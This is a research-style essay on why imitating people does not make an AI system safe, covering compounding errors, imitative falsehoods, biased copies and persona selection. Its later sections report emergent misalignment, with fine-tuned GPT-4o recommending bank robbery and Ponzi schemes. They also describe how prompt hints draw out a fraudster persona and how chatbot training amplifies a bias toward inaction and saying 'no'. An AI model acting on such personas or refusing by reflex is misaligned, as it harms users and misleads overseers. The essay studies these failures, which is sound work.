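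Christiano concludes that training an algorithm to imitate a person doesn't guarantee that it will do only things she would do. Nor do we want that guarantee, he says, since the right behavior for this robot is something the person never does. He would fall back on maximization, where developers either infer what the person is trying to achieve and have the robot pursue it, or train the robot to score well with a rater who judges how well it reproduces the intended behavior. When he wrote the essay, he thought this was the only response anyone really understood, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation because maximization has its own problems.

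### The direction of the divergence

The two directions give different answers when the imitator can do each thing the person does but not the mixture. Suppose a driver avoids an obstacle by passing one meter to its left or one meter to its right, equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.2 meters on each side. The imitator's positions can only follow a single bell curve.

Under the log loss, the best bell curve is centered on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 1.02 meters. It puts the car within half a meter of the obstacle's center on 38% of drives, compared with 0.6% for the driver. When the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, the best curve covers one side of the obstacle and ignores the other. Its divergence from the driver is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it is as safe as the driver. *f-GAIL* (2020) explains that the log loss's direction weights each discrepancy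 by the demonstrator's probability, while the opposite direction weights it by the imitator's. An imitator that never goes right is therefore penalized little in the opposite direction for getting the right-hand side wrong.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) reports this pattern in experiments, where imitators trained in the log loss's direction steered unsafely between the demonstrator's options, while those trained in the reverse direction settled on one of them. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also says that averaging can be dangerous and that researchers often recommend the reverse direction for imitation.

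That recommendation assumes that what the imitator leaves out doesn't matter. Suppose the dental receptionist consults the dentist about 2% of emails, the ones that mention medication. If the imitator can't tell those emails from the rest, a copy that never consults him but otherwise keeps her proportions scores only ln(1/0.98), or 0.02 nats, in the reverse direction. Its log loss is infinite. The reverse direction would also penalize a copy only slightly for dropping a rare lie. Both directions depend only on how often the receptionist and the copy take each action, not on how much the action matters.

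The reverse direction is also harder to use because it requires an estimate of how likely the receptionist would have been to do what the imitator just did, and her record shows only what she did. *f-GAIL* lets the training procedure learn a divergence from a large family, so developers don't have to choose between the two directions, but they still have to decide what counts as a good divergence.

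A more flexible model would remove the driver's problem, because a curve with two peaks fits both sides. Language models have this flexibility when predicting each piece of text, since they assign a separate probability to every possible next piece.

### Information the demonstrator had and the imitator lacks

Suppose patients email a dental practice to ask for particular appointment slots, 60% of which are free, and the receptionist checks the diary and answers truthfully. The practice trains a model on her emails without giving it the diary. If nothing in a patient's email hints at the answer, the best imitator replies "it's free" to a random 60% of requests. It therefore offers a taken slot on 24% of requests (0.6 × 0.4), which the receptionist never does. A sensible person without the diary would write "let me check", but the receptionist never needed to, so that reply isn't in the training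 data.

The model's next email may be worse. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it, so every opened box in the record contains the prize. An imitator that doesn't know opens a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the prize's location caused the choice. The imitator's random choice is not evidence, but a model that has learned only to predict the record treats it as if it were.

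Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, written do(*a*), which carry no information about what came before them. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

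The second leaves out *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would have acted this way given the hidden fact.

Suppose the model at the dental practice has written "it's free" and the patient replies that the website shows the slot as taken. The website shows this for 90% of taken slots and, by mistake, for 10% of free ones. The receptionist never calls a taken slot free, so on the first formula the slot is certainly free, whatever the website shows, and the model confirms the appointment. On the second formula, the probability that the slot is free is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, and the model has reason to withdraw its claim.

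Although the correction doesn't prevent the first wrong email, since the model still has to guess, it lets the model learn from later evidence. Under broad conditions, the model's policy then converges to the expert's. But Ortega and colleagues stress that computing the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which here means knowing that the diary influenced the replies. A developer who has only the emails may not know that a diary exists.

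The delusion doesn't arise if the input contains the hidden fact or lets the model infer it. If the input includes the diary, both formulas give the same answer. More emails only make the model's estimate of the 60% more precise. The example also violates a condition of the safety theorems for the imitator that asks for help, because the receptionist would correct the program's false email but has no reason to correct a true one of her own.

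### Small errors that compound

Even an imitator with all the relevant information makes mistakes, and a mistake can lead to situations that are missing from the record. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the imitator errs at an average rate of ε per step in situations the demonstrator encounters, and each step of a *T*-step task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The imitator's expected total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *T*²ε.

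For ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10, whereas isolated mistakes would add up to only 0.1. The total can reach 10 because ε is an average, and the errors can all fall early. Suppose the imitator gets the first of 100 emails wrong 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes as long as the conversation stays on the receptionist's usual path. Its average error rate is 0.001. If a bad first email spoils all 100, the expected number of spoiled emails is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

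Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers train an imitator on the demonstrations, let it act, and ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reached. They add her answers to the data, retrain, and repeat. Over *T* steps, an imitator with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself incurs at most *uT*ε more loss than the demonstrator, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

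If she can always correct a mistake within about one step, *u* is about 1 and the bound is 0.1. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound returns to 10, so DAgger helps least with irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

Foster and colleagues showed that log loss does better than the older bound suggests. They look at the chance that the imitator and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a whole task. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because their histories are identical until the first disagreement. In the example above, the chance is 10%, which is not apparent from the average error rate. Log losses add up over a conversation, so training on them directly limits the chance of any disagreement.

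For such a demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and *n* the number of recorded conversations. Length enters only through *R* and |Π|. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 conversations, δ = 0.05 and up to one point for each of 100 emails, the shortfall is at most 0.85 points out of 100. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks didn't make the normalized shortfall worse.

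The bound requires the true policy to be among the candidates. Even when it is, quadratic growth returns if training counts mismatches instead of using the log loss, or if it learns a separate rule for every step and each step can earn a reward. The number of demonstrations needed can also grow quadratically if the demonstrator's behavior varies. In the worst case, conversations twice as long require four times as many demonstrations to keep the total shortfall the same. This case matters for copying humans because most people's behavior varies. Asking the demonstrator for help during training doesn't improve the worst case, though the number of demonstrations needed grows more slowly with length if single mistakes are recoverable.

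The problem is worse when no candidate matches the demonstrator, because training can then select a bad imitator over a nearly perfect one. Suppose there are two candidate models of the receptionist. One copies her perfectly except that it can never produce a reply she sends once in 10,000 emails, and the other picks every reply at random. Once that rare reply appears in the training data, the first model has infinite log loss and the second doesn't, so training selects the random one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that failures of this kind can be arbitrarily bad.

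They also show that ruling out zero probabilities isn't enough. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is always finite. If conversations have 100 steps and the best candidate is at distance 0.001 from the demonstrator's conversations, training on the log loss may select a candidate whose distance is about 100 times larger, even with unlimited data. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have the same problem, although their example for this broader claim involves an extremely small mismatch. An alternative objective that compares whole conversations avoids the problem but is impractical to compute.

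*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this account with experiments in which the imitator sees less than the demonstrator. Errors grew strongly with task length under plain imitation, and less strongly under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth when the imitator could represent the demonstrator, so the paper suggests that a mismatch between imitator and demonstrator matters more than a shortage of data.

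A safety filter can also create a mismatch. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) studied a filter that replaces unsafe driving actions with safe ones. If the filter is in place during training, the imitation error grows linearly with the length of the drive. If it is added only after training, the error can grow quadratically, because the filter may put the car in situations it never learned to recover from.

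A robot chooses forces and angles from a continuous range, so it almost never matches a demonstrator exactly, and bounds that rely on exact matches don't apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of smooth, deterministic imitators can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances normally die away. If each step multiplied an error by 1.1, for instance, an error of 0.001 would reach 13.8 after 100 steps.

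Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the demonstrations don't distinguish. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would be a poor imitation. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrations destabilizes one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control led to larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller ones in the end.

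Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around the result. Robots can commit to several actions at a time, or use diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Even simple imitation works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But in systems where disturbances grow on their own, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once a robot acts on its own.

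### What more data or ability would fix

Errors caused by too few demonstrations shrink as more are recorded. The errors of the driver's single bell curve and the two poor models of the receptionist arise because the model can't represent the person, and they disappear once it can. They aren't failures of outer alignment under Hubinger's test, which allows every function from inputs to outputs as a possible model. In practice, the objective is still partly responsible, because even with unlimited data it can favor a much worse model over the best one available.

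The missing diary, by contrast, is a fault in what the developers specified. A model with unlimited data and ability would reach the lowest possible log loss and still offer patients slots that are taken. The developers can correct this by giving the model the diary, or by recording the receptionist while she works without it, so that the record contains "let me check". The second correction resembles remote control for the block-stacking robot, where the person has to use the robot's arm. In both cases, the demonstrator has to work under the machine's limitations for a faithful copy to be the system people wanted.

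## Copying people who are mistaken or biased

Giving the program the diary prevents false answers caused by its lacking information the receptionist had, but it doesn't help when the receptionist herself is wrong. Suppose the practice belongs to a chain with ten receptionists, who all answer the same number of emails. Patients with toothache often ask what they can do until their appointment. Six receptionists tell them to hold an aspirin against the gum, a home remedy that can burn it. The other four warn against this. The chain trains one model on all their emails, which don't show who wrote them. The model has also been trained on several dental textbooks.

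### When the true answer has the higher loss

The best imitator recommends the aspirin in 60% of its replies and has an expected log loss of 0.673 nats. A model that warned patients against it 90% of the time would give much better advice, but its loss would be 1.42 nats. One that always warned them would have infinite loss. A model can learn from the textbooks that aspirin burns gums, but its loss on the emails still depends only on how well it predicts what receptionists write. If a model starts out giving good advice, further training on the emails makes the advice worse.

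Christiano distinguishes between answering a question honestly and answering it as a human would. He doesn't think anyone has a precise general definition of an honest answer, but the two differ because, as everyone accepts, people can be mistaken or manipulated. In his example, an intruder enters a data center, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and alters them to hide the visit. A person who relied on the logs would say that nobody came in, so a model that imitates people gives the same answer, even if it has detected the intruder.

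If an intruder entered and the logs were altered, "no one entered" is false on any reasonable reading. One reader objected that it might be a reasonable answer if the only visitor was authorized, and in that situation the line between honest and human answers can blur. The intruder case is also harder to fix than the aspirin case, where the receptionists disagree with each other, so a developer who reads their emails can see that some must be wrong. If everyone who labels the data trusts the altered logs, a developer can't find the mistake by looking at the data.

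### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if the model's training data makes it likely. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave a different kind of false answer when they asked it for 1241 × 123. It answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough from its data. A larger model should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it matches its training data more closely.

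To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. They tested an initial batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. A reply counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted as truthful. The models generated their replies by choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step.

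The largest GPT-3 did best among the models, giving truthful answers 58% of the time with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A human participant scored 94%. GPT-3's answers were both false and informative 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

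Vague replies like the smallest model's count as truthful, which raises small models' scores. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model could give a vague reply. Dropping questions that the largest GPT-3 got right could have biased the test against it, but GPT-Neo/J wasn't used to select questions and showed the same trend. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those questions. So the form of the questions probably doesn't explain the result.

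The human score of 94% is harder to interpret because it comes from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access and about two minutes for each. A faithful copy of a typical member of the public, answering from memory, might also score well below that.

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) revises the test and reports that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. This doesn't refute the prediction about imitative falsehoods, which concerned models trained only to imitate text. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet further for use as an assistant, and Lin and colleagues had suggested that training on other objectives would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would.

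The newer scores are also hard to trust. Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The revised version, which offers one true and one false answer to each question, has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negations helped most, which makes sense because the right response to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the same classifier does little better than chance. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*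 (2026) also mentions evidence that test material has ended up in training data. I would therefore use TruthfulQA as evidence about the imitators of 2021, not as a measure of how truthful current models are.

### Random errors and shared errors

The models in the original test chose the likeliest text, whereas a faithful imitator gives each answer as often as people do. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the model samples faithfully, and near 0 it almost always gives the likeliest answer. For a question with two possible answers, the effect depends on whether the majority is right:

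| Temperature | Accuracy if 60% of people are right | Accuracy if 60% share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a low temperature, the receptionists' model recommends the aspirin to practically every patient, although four of the ten receptionists know better.

With more than two possible answers, the most likely answer can be right even when most people are wrong. If 30% of people know the answer and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 7%, so the most likely answer is right. Choosing the most likely answer therefore removes errors that differ from person to person. But it makes things worse when one false answer is more common than the right one.

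*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses low-temperature sampling to explain how an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. The paper first proves that a faithful imitator can't do this if every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given question. Such an imitator answers as a randomly chosen demonstrator would, so its average score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best. If three receptionists are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their copy is right 80% of the time. Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote and can beat all three. It can also improve on a single demonstrator. If a receptionist misreads one date in two hundred at random, a copy that always picks her most likely reading never misreads one.

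Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the next move in online chess games played by people up to a given rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The improvement came mainly from a small share of positions, where a lower temperature made a large difference to the chance of winning.

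A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Players in its training games also varied less in their moves in common positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could devise.

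Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up with simulated experts who write about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it chose its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, models were about as accurate as the experts.

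Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote is unreliable. An imitator can still do better than its demonstrators if the demonstrators write mostly about what they know. Suppose a dentist answers 90% of questions on teeth and 50% of questions on tax correctly, and an accountant does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If both write equally about both subjects, a faithful copy of the pair also scores 70%. But if each writes three quarters of the time about their own subject, the copy scores 80%, without changing the temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because the dentist and the accountant are no longer equally likely to answer any given question.

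In simulations of this kind, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. However, the simulations appear to generate each expert's false beliefs separately, so they don't directly test what happens when most people share the same false belief.

A copy can also do worse than the people it imitates. If the dentist writes three quarters of the text about tax and the accountant writes three quarters of the text about teeth, the copy scores 60%, lower than either of them. Something similar may have happened with the broken mirror, since people who think it brings bad luck probably have more reason to write about it than people who don't.

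An imitator can also combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues tested their model on questions that no single expert could answer, because each required one fact from each of two experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

Lowering the temperature has a drawback for safety, because the model is no longer a faithful copy. Each of its replies may be one the demonstrator often gives, but a long series of them can be one she would almost never give. The receptionist who offers a slot 70% of the time has about a 3 in 10 quadrillion chance of offering one to 100 patients in a row. A copy that always picks her most likely reply does this every time. It also drops her rare precautions, such as consulting the dentist, along with her rare mistakes. Drawing on different people's specialties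 doesn't have this drawback, because the copy can remain faithful to the group.

### Biases stronger than people's own

Shared errors include habits of judgment as well as false beliefs. One such habit is *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how a representative U.S. sample of 285 people and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 22 dilemmas. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

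The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required doing nothing.

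Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias in a second study with 474 participants and a third with 491. The third used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The models were also biased toward answering "no". Rewording a Reddit dilemma so that the same choice meant "no" instead of "yes" shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Such a model may therefore give opposite advice depending on whether someone asks if they should leave a meeting to help a roommate or if they should stay.

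Imitation could produce exaggerated biases like these if models favor whatever is most common. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that language models tend to replicate the most common patterns in their data. A mild human preference for inaction could then become nearly unanimous in a model's answers, just as sampling at a low temperature can raise an answer's probability from 60% to nearly 100%.

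Cheung and colleagues' fourth study suggests a different cause, which is chatbot training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that was only pretrained, one further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, further trained on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not. Pretraining and Centaur's further training both consist of imitating people, so in this comparison the imitators were less biased than the model trained to behave well. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a similar pattern in other research, which recommends pretrained models or models like Centaur for simulating people.

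This evidence comes from one family of models, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. It scored models on a range of cognitive biases, compared their overall patterns, and found that pretraining was the main cause of these patterns, while chance variation in training had a small effect. The two results could both be right if pretraining determines most of a model's biases and chatbot training adds or strengthens a few, including the tendency to say "no".

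Measuring these biases is also difficult. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Cheung and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing logically equivalent wordings of the same dilemma, since inconsistency between wordings is part of what they measure. The four models they tested are now old, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

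Models show biases in medicine as well as in moral dilemmas. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which models giving clinical recommendations showed biases that were in many cases larger than those of practicing doctors.

### Whether honest mistakes count against imitation

Suppose a receptionist believes that holding an aspirin against the gum relieves toothache. A copy of her would recommend it too, and patients who followed the advice would burn their gums. The copy would still pass Hubinger's test, which allows for honest mistakes, because it tries to help the patient, as she does. Imitation can therefore be outer aligned at optimum in Hubinger's sense and still produce harmful advice, and more accurate imitation won't fix this.

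If the model has read the textbooks, its mistake is less clearly an honest one. A receptionist who knew that aspirin burns gums and recommended it anyway would be reckless at best. A defender of imitation can reply that the model uses the textbooks only to predict what textbooks say, and that its replies to patients come from a copy of someone who hasn't read them. This reply works if the test covers only the model's behavior, because the copy behaves exactly like a well-meaning person. But it excuses the mistake by pointing to the receptionist's ignorance, even though the system the patient is using could have given the right answer.

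The chain could get better advice about aspirin from the system in several ways. It could train the model only on the four receptionists who give the right answer, or label the emails by author and ask for a reply in the style of one of those four. GPT-3 improved when its prompt encouraged truthful answers, which suggests that this kind of request can work. The chain could also reward correct advice directly, but the model would then no longer be a pure imitator, and the Llama comparison suggests that such training can introduce other biases. All of these remedies require someone who knows which answer is right. In the case of the altered surveillance logs, the people choosing the demonstrators and giving the rewards would be as mistaken as the people whose answers the model copies.

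## Copying people who mean harm or who serve themselves

The receptionists who recommend aspirin want their patients to feel better. Suppose the chain's records also include emails from people with worse intentions, such as a former employee who told patients to pay their deposits into his own account. A faithful imitator of everyone in the records would write such emails too, at the same rate. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for unlikely events doesn't help, because some fraud is likely when the demonstrator is a group that includes fraudsters.

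### How an imitator of a crowd picks a character

A model that imitates many people predicts their writing better if it infers who is probably writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these persist, a speaker's first few sentences help predict the next ones.

Suppose fraudsters wrote 1% of the 100,000 emails in the record. Honest staff open an email by mentioning an overdue deposit once in 1,000 emails, and fraudsters do so once in 20, which makes the opening 50 times likelier to come from a fraudster. The 99,000 honest emails contain 99 of these openings and the 1,000 others contain 50. So 50 of the 149 emails that open this way come from fraudsters, and a faithful imitator that receives the opening should continue as a fraudster 34% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

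$$P(\text{fraudster}\mid\text{opening})=\frac{0.01\times 50}{0.01\times 50+0.99\times 1}=\frac{0.50}{1.49}\approx 0.34$$

No other answer has a lower log loss. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also describes pretrained language models as mixtures of personas.

The model's own words then become part of the context. If its first sentence is one that a fraudster is ten times more likely to write than an honest person, the odds that the writer is a fraudster rise from 50:99 to 500:99, and the chance that the next sentence also comes from a fraudster is 83%. A faithful imitator therefore tends to keep writing as the kind of person it started as. About a third of its emails with this opening read as a fraudster's from start to finish, and the rest are entirely honest.

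Fraudsters' emails make up only 1% of the model's output if prompts are distributed as they were in the record. But a user who wants the model to imitate a fraudster can add more hints to the prompt. The table shows the chance of getting a fraudster's email if a fraudster is 50 times as likely as anyone else to write each hint and the hints are independent.

| Fraudsters' share of the record | No hint | One hint | Two hints | Three hints |
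|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 34% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 71% | 99.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 20% | 93% |

Filtering the emails moves the model to a lower row of the table. If the chain deletes nine in ten of the fraudsters' emails, an innocent patient who mentions a deposit is about seven times less likely to set off a fraud, but the chance barely changes for someone who supplies three hints.

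Cohen and Hutter accept that a user can deliberately make an imitator play a villain, and mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, but this doesn't address fraud, which some humans do know how to commit.

Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that has never seen a fraudulent email is less able to warn patients about one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) mentions research in which pretraining on more toxic text produced models that were easier to detoxify afterwards.

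Developers can also supply hints. Suppose the chain checks its authors and puts a mark on the emails of those who pass. If 90% of honest authors and only 1 in 1,000 fraudsters pass, adding the mark to the prompt cuts the 34% chance to 0.06%. With three hints of fraud in the prompt, however, the chance is still 58% even with the mark. The mark also has to come from the developer. An email whose author claims to be honest may well be more likely to come from a fraudster, so asking the model to continue such an email could increase the risk.

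Chatbot training is a stronger version of this remedy. It favors one persona, the Assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* says this training takes away a pretrained model's flexibility to adopt whatever personality fits the context, so the 34% describes a pretrained model better than a chatbot. But as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, the training shifts weight toward the Assistant without eliminating the other personas. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished chatbot.

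A bad persona that never appears by default may still appear when a user asks for it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes a method meant to make a chosen persona hard to bring out, even with explicit instructions.

The chain could record only a few hired demonstrators instead of a crowd. If 1% of applicants are fraudsters, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A background check that stops nine in ten fraudsters and few honest people reduces this to about 1%, whereas filtering a huge record almost certainly leaves some fraud behind. However, a fraudster who does get hired writes a tenth of the data. The larger problem is that ten people can't write enough text to train a capable language model from scratch. In practice the chain would take a model pretrained on the internet and train it further on the ten demonstrators' data, so the model could still imitate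 malicious people from the internet.

### Narrow bad examples that spread

A model can also pick up harmful behavior that its fine-tuning data doesn't contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

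Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that bad advice has the same effect. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and math, and give each question a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers produced a broadly misaligned model, and the correct answers didn't. When a user needed cash quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

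*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four open models from three families. Vetter and colleagues trained the models on 5,400 examples of bad answers in medicine, law or computer security, then sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Another AI model graded between 17% and 35% of the answers as misaligned. When they trained on good answers from the same areas instead, it graded at most one answer in 240 as misaligned. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this test is unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds, though the gap between the two groups is large.

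The usual explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would give the answers it is learning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most telling control from the original study, in which the requests say that the flawed code is for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappears, although the code is nearly identical. This fits the explanation, because a well-meaning teacher would also write that code.

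Bayes' rule shows why many weak hints could matter. Suppose a malicious programmer is only 1% more likely than a careless one to write each piece of flawed code. After 6,000 independent pieces by the same author, the odds of malice grow by a factor of 1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10²⁵. In the security course, a teacher is as likely as a criminal to write the code, so the odds stay the same. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation. Models that misbehave in a third of their answers don't assign near certainty to malice. But the gradual adjustments of training could push them in the same direction.

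Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learns such personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies the personas because doing so makes those answers more probable, which lowers the loss.

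They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It too became misaligned, and the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. They take this as a sign that the character was already in the model, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of persona directions from one model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model without that fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

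The character explanation is probably incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

### Whether this is imitation

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad car advice might also recommend robbing banks, is a fact about how models generalize beyond their data. It doesn't show that a perfect imitator of a bad mechanic would be malicious. People who give bad advice about cars don't usually recommend robbing banks, so a model that does is a poor copy of a mechanic who was merely incompetent. It might be a good copy of one who was trying to get his customers killed. We can't tell from the training examples which kind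 of mechanic gave the advice, because they are all about cars.

The bad answers in these experiments also came from AI models, so the models trained on them weren't imitating humans. Wang and colleagues tested human mistakes instead, fine-tuning GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories, wrong solutions to math problems, and flawed questions and answers from a broader collection. The effect almost disappeared, with misalignment below 1% among models that stayed coherent. Some models did give misaligned answers, but they had also become incoherent, and harmless human data produced nearly the same result.

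This is reassuring for a chain whose receptionists make honest mistakes, but it is little evidence about copying malicious people, because programmers who leave a security hole in a public project mostly do so by accident. If the model infers character, it should infer a fallible programmer, and the result looks consistent with that.

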